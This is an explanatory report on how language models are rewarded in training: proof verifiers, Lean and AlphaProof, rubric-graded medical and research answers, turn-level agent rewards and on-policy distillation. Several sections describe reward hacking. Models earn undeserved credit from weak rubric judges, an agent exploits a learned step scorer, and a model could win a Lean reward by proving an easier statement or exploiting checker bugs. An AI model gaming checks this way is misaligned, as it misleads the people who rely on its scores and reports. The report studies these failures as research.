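In a proof, the written steps are the result. The verifier doesn't grade the exploratory reasoning that the generator does before writing the proof, so a false start doesn't lower the score if the final proof is sound. In this respect the score works much like an outcome reward, but for a complete argument rather than a final answer.

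The source of the signal fits the bitter-lesson reading better. People supplied the first grades, and computation replaced human grading as training went on. But people also wrote the grading criteria, so automatic grading extends the experts' standards to new proofs. This dependence on human standards may matter less in mathematics than elsewhere, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid.

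Shao and colleagues didn't compare their method with a version that scored each step, or with one that kept using human graders throughout. So their results show that a computed score for a whole proof can work, but not that it scales better than either alternative.

### Formal proof and AlphaProof's reward

Proofs written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean don't need a learned verifier. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean users normally build a proof by applying *tactics*, small programs that each advance the argument by a logical step. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work, so it provides, at very low cost, the kind of step-by-step feedback that human labellers supplied for PRM800K.

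DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this environment. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that it receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies until it completes a proof that Lean accepts. A proof that takes 12 tactics therefore earns a total of −12. The penalty is the same for every valid tactic, whether or not it helps. Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion, and a program could apply valid tactics forever without proving anything.

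AlphaProof judges progress with a learned value function that estimates, as a negative number, how many tactics remain. A tactic that improves the estimate from −12 to −8 gains four points, minus one point for using the tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that need three and seven more tactics, the program counts the longer branch, −7, rather than the sum, −10. This encourages it to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

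The value function guides a tree search, a combination that DeepSeek tried for R1 and abandoned. This combination is better suited to formal proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that formal proofs have explicit intermediate states, exact feedback, and large libraries of results to reuse. AlphaProof can also save any intermediate state and resume the search from there.

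AlphaProof's training problems needed no answer key either. A language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it was still a precise statement to prove or disprove.

Ease of checking doesn't readily explain AlphaProof, which relied heavily on a step-level signal in a field where checking is extremely easy. AlphaProof fits the bitter lesson better, because it learned that signal from its own attempts. But DeepMind built it before outcome rewards became dominant in 2025, so it isn't an example of a return to step-level signals.

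AlphaProof kept improving with more computation, but it needed a great deal more. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved 33.2% with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 500 chip-days per problem, most of which went into further training on variations of the problem, it solved 58.3%. The gain of 25 percentage points took 360,000 times as much computation. At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the three it solved. Together with a geometry program, it finished one point short of gold.

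### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

General-purpose models can now write formal proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The agents followed a known proof and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. A researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which part to finish soon. Early attempts stalled because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof and how they depended on each other.

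In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43 million lines in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures.

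These projects checked mathematics that people had already worked out. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 7,500 definitions and theorems a second. By comparison, several mathematicians studied Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for two months before one of them exposed its critical gap.

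Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that it is the right statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, in which the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. If a developer rewarded a model whenever Lean accepted its code, the model could earn the reward by proving something easier. For the Riemann hypothesis, the reviewers used two independent tools to compare the theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted.

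The checking software can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models found bugs in Lean's core in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He hadn't seen an agent do this without being told to. He wrote one of the programs that later checked the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

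None of these projects tested which rewards work best in training, but they suggest another way to train models on proofs, in which a model translates its argument into Lean and earns a reward if Lean accepts it. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, far too many for one training attempt, but olympiad proofs are much shorter. If models can translate proofs reliably and with little computation, developers may have less need for a learned verifier like DeepSeek's, at least in mathematics.

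### OpenAI's unit distance result

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It produced an ordinary written proof, which outside mathematicians checked. Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

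In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the system a "general-purpose reasoning model" and said that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a procedure around it to search through proof strategies. o3 also succeeded in programming contests without a designed search. But OpenAI didn't disclose in the announcement what rewards or training data it used, or how it graded proofs during training, if it did. The model could have learned from final answers, a learned verifier, formal proofs or a mixture of these, so its success doesn't support either reading over the other.

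## Medicine, writing and research reports: rubrics in place of an answer key

Medical advice, short stories and literature reviews have no answer key, and no proof assistant can check them. To train models on such work, developers often have a judge, usually another language model, score responses against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard way to train on tasks without verifiable answers. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek had trained R1 with a learned preference model, which gave each response one unexplained score. A rubric breaks that judgement into criteria that people can read.

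### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge decides whether a response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria there are. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, the formula gives the outcome reward used in RLVR.

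One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. A formula based on his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to three invented responses:

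| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Cautious dose, with working | Cautious dose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit is severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

If these were the only three attempts, GRPO would give them advantages of −0.49, +1.39 and −0.90. Training would favour the best response, but it would discourage the bare correct dose more strongly than the overdose. With an answer key, the correct dose would have passed and the overdose would have failed. When a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, the points gained for good working can outweigh those lost for a dangerous conclusion.

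Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This hides how the judge weighs the criteria, but it gave the best results overall.

### What rubric training achieved

For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training with a judge that rated responses without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. The GPQA gain is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key, whereas the HealthBench grades came from GPT-4o-mini, which had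 also supplied the training rewards.

A smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts compared sources of the criteria:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
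| Model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were as useful as the physicians', but only when the model had seen a reference answer. Rubrics written without one did barely better than a plain rating against the reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a good answer to compare with, and the rubric adds a few points by spelling out what makes that answer good.

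### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric fixed in advance can't reward a discovery or punish a bad habit that its writer didn't foresee. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore rewrote the criteria while they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. For each question:

1. A language model writes initial criteria after searching the web.
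2. The model in training researches and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the reports and adds criteria. Some reward useful findings, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
4. A judge scores the finished reports. The system drops any new criterion on which every report scores the same, and keeps those that best separate the reports.

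This training raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's much larger Deep Research system averaged 64.9, though the team ran it on only 100 questions for two of the benchmarks. Updating the criteria added up to two points compared with keeping the initial ones, and the gap widened as training went on.

Training worked nearly as well without a judge stronger than the model. When Qwen3-8B, the model that training started from, wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

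Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model (2025) judge its own work too. Kimi's announcement of K2 cites research reports as an example of work usually considered unverifiable. On such tasks, K2 writes several responses, compares them in pairs against rubrics, and learns from the resulting ranking. Moonshot AI also keeps training K2 as a critic on problems that have a checker, which is meant to improve its judgement of open-ended work along with its judgement of mathematics and code. If good judgement carries over in this way, checkers can also improve training on tasks they can't score.

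People wrote K2's general criteria, which cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. To prevent reward hacking, they also barred responses from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why the response is good. Moonshot AI acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers where caution is appropriate. K2 later won 85% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, but a model judged those too, and the figure reflects all of K2's training.

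Letting a model choose its own criteria is riskier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that the model could write a few trivial criteria and satisfy those, so its training method also scores each answer against a separate reference rubric.

### Learning to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps increasing the bias. The biases it lists include preferences for long answers, flattery, and statements in a response that the response is good. K2's second prohibition was meant to stop such statements.

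Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's improvement was of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit, and calculated what share of them, by weight, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected:

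| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the model was newly earning was undeserved. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. The judge's most common error was to accept a response that met only part of a criterion. In the bicarbonate example, the judge would give full credit for "150 mEq" even if the response never mentioned the four hours.

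A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

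Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. People can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a separate factual error doesn't lower the score. The explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, and the judges that worked without rubrics were also language models.

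*Rubric Dropout* makes a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step, though this can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on the hard part of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering.

### Cheap judges and reliable ones

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that, despite the weak judge's failure, developers do not need the best available model for grading. They trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, produced scores within about one point of the best judge on average. Grading 1,000 medical responses with it costs about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges.

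Training with some judges seriously harmed the model. When Qwen3-8B was trained on its own verdicts, it scored lower than before training, even though those verdicts agreed fairly well with the reference judges'. DR Tulu succeeded with the same model as judge, so the outcome depends heavily on the rest of the setup. Plesner and colleagues also tested with the same kind of rubrics they trained with, so their results can't show whether the models improved on the rubrics at the expense of overall quality, which Mahmoud and colleagues found can happen.

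Grading costs $0.45 per 1,000 responses, or less than a twentieth of a cent each, while each of R1-Zero's attempts cost about 4 cents. Open-ended work is therefore no longer expensive to check, at least when responses are short, but the grades are unreliable. The cheap-checker reading can explain slower progress on such work only if it is about reliability rather than price.

### An outcome reward with a softer checker

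In most of these systems, the judge scores the finished response, and every token gets the same advantage from that score. The rubric reward is then an outcome reward based on a model's judgment instead of an exact check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier rubric methods because giving every token the same advantage leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved.

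Some criteria nevertheless assess the method, such as "Applies the formula correctly", which covers how the response arrives at a dose. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science, awards points for correct intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases half of its reward for research reports on a rubric and another tenth on the model's use of search. Like DeepSeek's proof verifier, such rewards can depend on the steps without scoring each step separately.

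If outcome rewards replaced step labels because results were easy to check, step signals should return where results are hard to check. The developers of the first rubric systems instead kept scoring whole responses and accepted a less reliable checker. *FaithMed* (2026) does score each step of a medical investigation, using criteria for asking, searching, appraising evidence, applying it and assessing the result. But it adds these scores to a reward for the correct final answer, so it doesn't test the prediction on work without an answer key.

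Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Dr.Credit*. They used the same rubrics to reward an 8-billion-parameter research agent in two ways. A judge scored the final report and also gave credit each time the agent opened a web page with new evidence for one of the criteria. The system recorded the evidence already found, so the agent couldn't earn full credit repeatedly for the same fact. The agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for an otherwise identical agent trained on report scores alone. Training also took 15% less time, partly because the agent learned to research more efficiently.

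When Zhu and colleagues removed the outcome reward from the research turns and left only the step credit, the average on three of the benchmarks fell by 2.3 points. So step signals have returned to some open-ended work, but as an addition to outcome rewards. It is less clear that they returned because these tasks lack an answer key, since PRIME's step rewards also helped in mathematics and code. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

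### Do rubrics build human knowledge back in?

A rubric lists what someone thinks a good answer contains, which looks like the practice Sutton warned against, building human knowledge into AI. Grading with a rubric is also what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, because the judge scores the medical advice without anyone finding out whether the patient recovers.

One reply is that models now write most of the criteria, but how well they do it depends on what they are given. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model given a reference answer matched the physicians. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models write criteria for 1,147 difficult comparisons between responses, and the models did far worse than experts. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, model-written rubrics and a version revised by people gave broadly similar scores, but the revised version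 was stricter. Mahmoud and colleagues report that HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and on things to avoid, compared with 8.6% in the automatically generated rubrics. Models seem good at turning an expert's answer into a checklist, but worse at working out for themselves what could go wrong.

The other reply is that stating a goal differs from prescribing a method. A chess program needs a definition of checkmate, and that definition doesn't limit how it plays. By this standard, "recommends about 150 mEq" is a goal, while "applies the formula correctly" prescribes a method. A model that found a better way to calculate the dose would lose a third of its reward in the four-criterion example. *FaithMed* prescribes even more, since its criteria follow the stages of investigation that doctors are taught.

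The distinction answers only part of the objection, because some goals, unlike checkmate, also contain beliefs that could be mistaken. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, the rubric would penalise a model that discovered this and said so.

The bitter-lesson reading also predicts that hand-designed criteria will become less competitive as computation grows. DR Tulu's widening lead offers some support for using computation to keep criteria up to date, but it doesn't test this prediction, because models also wrote the fixed criteria in that comparison. Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' criteria with a model's, but they used only one small model and one set of 3,500 prompts, so their result can't show how the difference changes with more computation.

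## Long agent tasks: rewards for each turn and token-level teaching by another model

A language model acting as an agent works in *turns*. In each turn, the model takes an action, such as a web search or a command, and a tool or a person responds. In the Microsoft AI production run that Lambert cites, a typical software engineering attempt took 249 turns. If the only reward comes at the end, the training algorithm has to spread credit over all of them. Companies have trained successful agents this way, but researchers have also developed rewards for each turn, and several recent models learned partly from a second model that scored every token.

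### Agents trained on outcomes

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers research questions with a search tool, a text browser and a coding tool. On average, it takes 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot AI trained the agent by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and the company attributes almost all of the rise to this training.

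The reward varies from step to step, but only with the attempt's length. If a correct attempt has $T$ steps and earns an outcome reward $r$, step $i$ receives:

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step of a correct 10-step attempt would receive a reward of 0.63, and the first step of a correct 20-step attempt would receive 0.38. The agent therefore learns to prefer shorter research, although nobody judges whether a particular search was useful.

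In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *introducing deep research*, it learned by end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, so training adjusted the whole research process together. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025), a model graded the responses against known answers or, for more open-ended tasks, against rubrics.

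Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, discussed the choice in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At his previous company, Tobin had built agents as a graph of operations, in which people fix the order of the steps and a language model makes some of the decisions. This produced prototypes quickly, but they failed in situations the designers hadn't foreseen. He said people in the field keep relearning that models usually come up with better solutions than people write by hand, which is close to Sutton's lesson. Tobin would still write some rules by hand, such as one that keeps a model away from a particular database.

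*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* reports similar success with another search agent, ASearcher. With a summarising tool and 16 parallel attempts at each question, ASearcher outperformed both Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher. Outcome rewards can therefore train agents over dozens of steps, but these results don't show whether finer rewards would have worked better or more efficiently.

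### Why one final reward weakens

Suppose an agent handles each turn correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. It will succeed on 82% of 10-turn tasks but only 0.6% of 250-turn tasks. A failed 250-turn attempt will contain about five mistakes, but GRPO will give the 245 or so correct turns the same negative advantage as the mistakes. This is the credit assignment problem again. Ord's point also still applies, that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit however long the attempt is.

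Real attempts contain the same mixture of good and bad steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts by five models. A step got +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

| Source of the tasks | Correct steps in failed attempts | Wrong steps in successful attempts |
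|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (using tools over several turns) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

Outcome training would discourage the correct steps in the failed attempts and reinforce the wrong steps in the successful ones. The labels probably understate the first problem, because the annotators also gave −1 to any later step that depended on a mistake. The attempts were also short, averaging 3 to 16 steps depending on the source and the result.

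Longer tasks seem to gain more from finer rewards. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) removed the turn-level rewards from its search system and kept only the final reward. Scores fell by an average of 3.91% on questions that need one lookup and by 15.23% on questions that need several.

However, an agent's steps are harder to score than a line of algebra, because the mistake may be something the agent failed to do. Fan and colleagues gave this as a reason TIPS worked less well for agents. In one labelled attempt, the agent accepted a user's claim without calling a tool to check it. The reply could look reasonable to a reader who didn't know that a check was possible.

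Judges found neutral steps the hardest to label. An agent that follows a valid link to a dead page, for example, has done nothing wrong, and whether a search was worthwhile may only become clear several turns later. Judges also often approved steps they shouldn't have. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly located the first mistake in only 65.8% of attempts.

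Rewarding an agent for its share of correct steps can also encourage it to give up early. The weakest agent in *AgentProcessBench* had a fairly high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

Even so, imperfect step judgements helped in choosing between finished attempts. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose among eight attempts at each GAIA task, it picked a correct one 56.6% of the time by judging only the outcomes, and 64.2% of the time when it also used step labels. These percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks.

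### Learning a reward for each turn

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a step scorer from an agent's own attempts at ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round of training had three stages:

1. The agent makes 10,000 attempts, playing the same games several times. For each action at a given point in a game, a program averages the final rewards of the attempts that took that action there.
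2. A process reward model learns to predict these averages.
3. The agent learns to choose actions that the process reward model scores highly, while staying close to its previous version.

The averages work like the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*, except that they discount later rewards. Three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, reached 76.1% with prompting alone. These figures compare the agent with its starting point and with other models, so they don't isolate the benefit of step rewards over outcome rewards.

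The agent also learned to exploit the scorer. In one run, its success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the process reward kept rising. Retraining the scorer on new attempts let the agent improve further, which matches what Cui and colleagues found in mathematics.

The averages in stage 1 require many attempts to pass through the same point. This is easy in a text game but difficult when an action, such as sending an email, can't be undone. To avoid repeated attempts, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning with the reference copy used in that training. An action gets a high score if the trained model is more likely to take it than the reference is. Like PRIME's implicit rewards, this score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, but it needs no separate scorer.

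Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the answer key to measure progress. After each tool call, they compute how likely a frozen copy of the starting model would be to write the correct answer, given everything the agent has found so far. If $\bar{\ell}_k$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + 0.1$, and the next turn's credit is:

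$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

The opening turns of a long search might go like this (the numbers are invented):

| Turn | Log-probability afterwards | Gap | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −4.9 | 5.0 | – |
| Search returns a list of links | −4.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Agent opens a page with a key fact | −2.4 | 2.5 | +0.69 |
| Agent reads a misleading page | −3.9 | 4.0 | −0.47 |

The credits add up to 0.22, which is also ln(5.0/4.0). The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so useless turns add nothing, as with advantages. The first search earns nothing, although it found the link to the key fact. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight, and the search then earns +0.10. They add the turn rewards to the usual outcome advantage. (The averaging means that the total no longer depends strictly on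 the two end points.)

Their comparison with outcome-only GRPO is well controlled, with the same starting models, tools and training questions. The scores are averages over four search benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | With turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone produced about three-quarters of the total improvement. The extra gain from turn rewards was slightly larger for the bigger model, so these results don't suggest that it disappears with scale, although two model sizes can't establish a trend. Each result comes from a single training run, and the noise is considerable. For example, after outcome-only training, the smaller model scored 44 and the larger one 37 on one of the four benchmarks.

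The weight given to turn rewards also matters. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, the small model scored 30.0 with outcome rewards and 35.6 with the best weight on turn rewards. At the highest weight tested, its score fell to 31.1. *TAMTRL* (2026) makes turn rewards depend on the outcome by multiplying each turn's score, which comes from a teacher model, by the final reward of 1 or 0. Every turn of a failed attempt then earns nothing, so the agent, unlike one trained with TRACE, can't learn from a good search that preceded a wrong answer.

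TRACE needs a short, known answer, so its results don't show how well turn rewards work without one. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence from emotional-support conversations. Its training method rewinds a simulated conversation and continues it from a particular reply to estimate how that reply affects the user. With the same total number of dialogue turns, this worked better than giving every reply the score of the whole conversation. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because a shorter horizon missed delayed effects and a longer one picked up noise from later replies.

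### On-policy distillation

A dense signal can also come from a model that is already good at the task. *Distillation* trains a student model to behave like a teacher model. Usually the student imitates text the teacher wrote, as smaller models did with R1's solutions. But after an early mistake, the student is soon in a situation that never arose in the teacher's text, and it hasn't learned how to continue from there.

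In *on-policy distillation*, the student model makes its own attempts and the teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses chess to compare this with two other training methods. Learning from outcome rewards is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won each game. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having an engine grade each move you make.

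One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes an attempt, and the system records the probability that the student gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens in the same position. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, so this takes a single pass.
3. The system computes an advantage for every token from the two probabilities.
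4. The training algorithm makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

For token $y_t$, which follows the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the advantage is:

$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a student model solving 2x + 3 = 7 has correctly reached 2x = 4 and begins the next line with "Subtract". The student gave this token a probability of 0.60, but the teacher model gives it only 0.05. The advantage is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training strongly discourages the token. If the only alternative was "Divide", its probability was 0.40 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher, so its advantage is about +0.87.

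Averaged over the student's own choices, the advantage is 0.60 × (−2.48) + 0.40 × 0.87 = −1.14. Without the minus sign, this average is the *reverse KL divergence*, 1.14, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

An outcome reward would have reinforced "Subtract", because the flawed solution still arrives at x = 2. The teacher penalises the mistake where it begins, but should penalise the following lines little, since they follow naturally from it. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as ordinary arithmetic and ignored melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

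The score measures agreement with the teacher. It doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct or makes success more likely, so a student can lose reward for a valid method that the teacher rarely uses. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That protects the student from learning to exploit a scorer's random errors, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

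Scoring only the token the student wrote is also brittle on long attempts, according to research summarised in the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026). LMSYS (2026) describes an alternative in which the teacher scores several tokens the student might have written at each position, which gives a fuller comparison of the two models.

### What the teacher saves

Alibaba's Qwen team had already compared the costs, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces its figures:

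| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had imitated 400,000 solutions and scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The researchers extrapolated that reaching 70% through imitation alone would take about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher would use to write the examples.

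A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a base model with outcome rewards, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

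That saving doesn't account for training the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab, quoting Sutton on search, suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, and that teaching a strategy takes much less computation once some model has found it. If this is right, on-policy distillation needs little computation to pass on strategies found through training with outcome rewards, but it can't replace the search for them.

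Distillation can also reuse training problems. When the researchers trained a student on a single calculus problem, with 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, it came close to its teacher's score on AIME. Repeated reinforcement learning on one problem often just teaches a model to memorise the answer. The student learned more than that because the teacher scored all of the student's reasoning.

### A model as its own teacher

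A teacher doesn't have to be a different model. In *self-distillation*, the same model plays both roles, but as the teacher it also sees extra context $c$, such as feedback on an earlier attempt or the record of a long work session:

$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose an agent learned on Monday that its company rejects expense claims without a manager's approval. It begins the next claim with "Submit" 60% of the time without the record of Monday's work in its prompt, but only 5% of the time with it. The advantage of "Submit" is again about −2.5. After enough of this training, the agent should ask for approval first even without the record.

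In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for this method because it needs no outside checker, only a model that can learn the right things from its context, and because it provides a signal for every token. He also thinks it is better than training a model to reproduce the transcript of its session, because people improve at a job by keeping a few useful insights rather than remembering every word of every day. By his estimate, 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to running models for users, and almost nothing the models learn there improves their weights.

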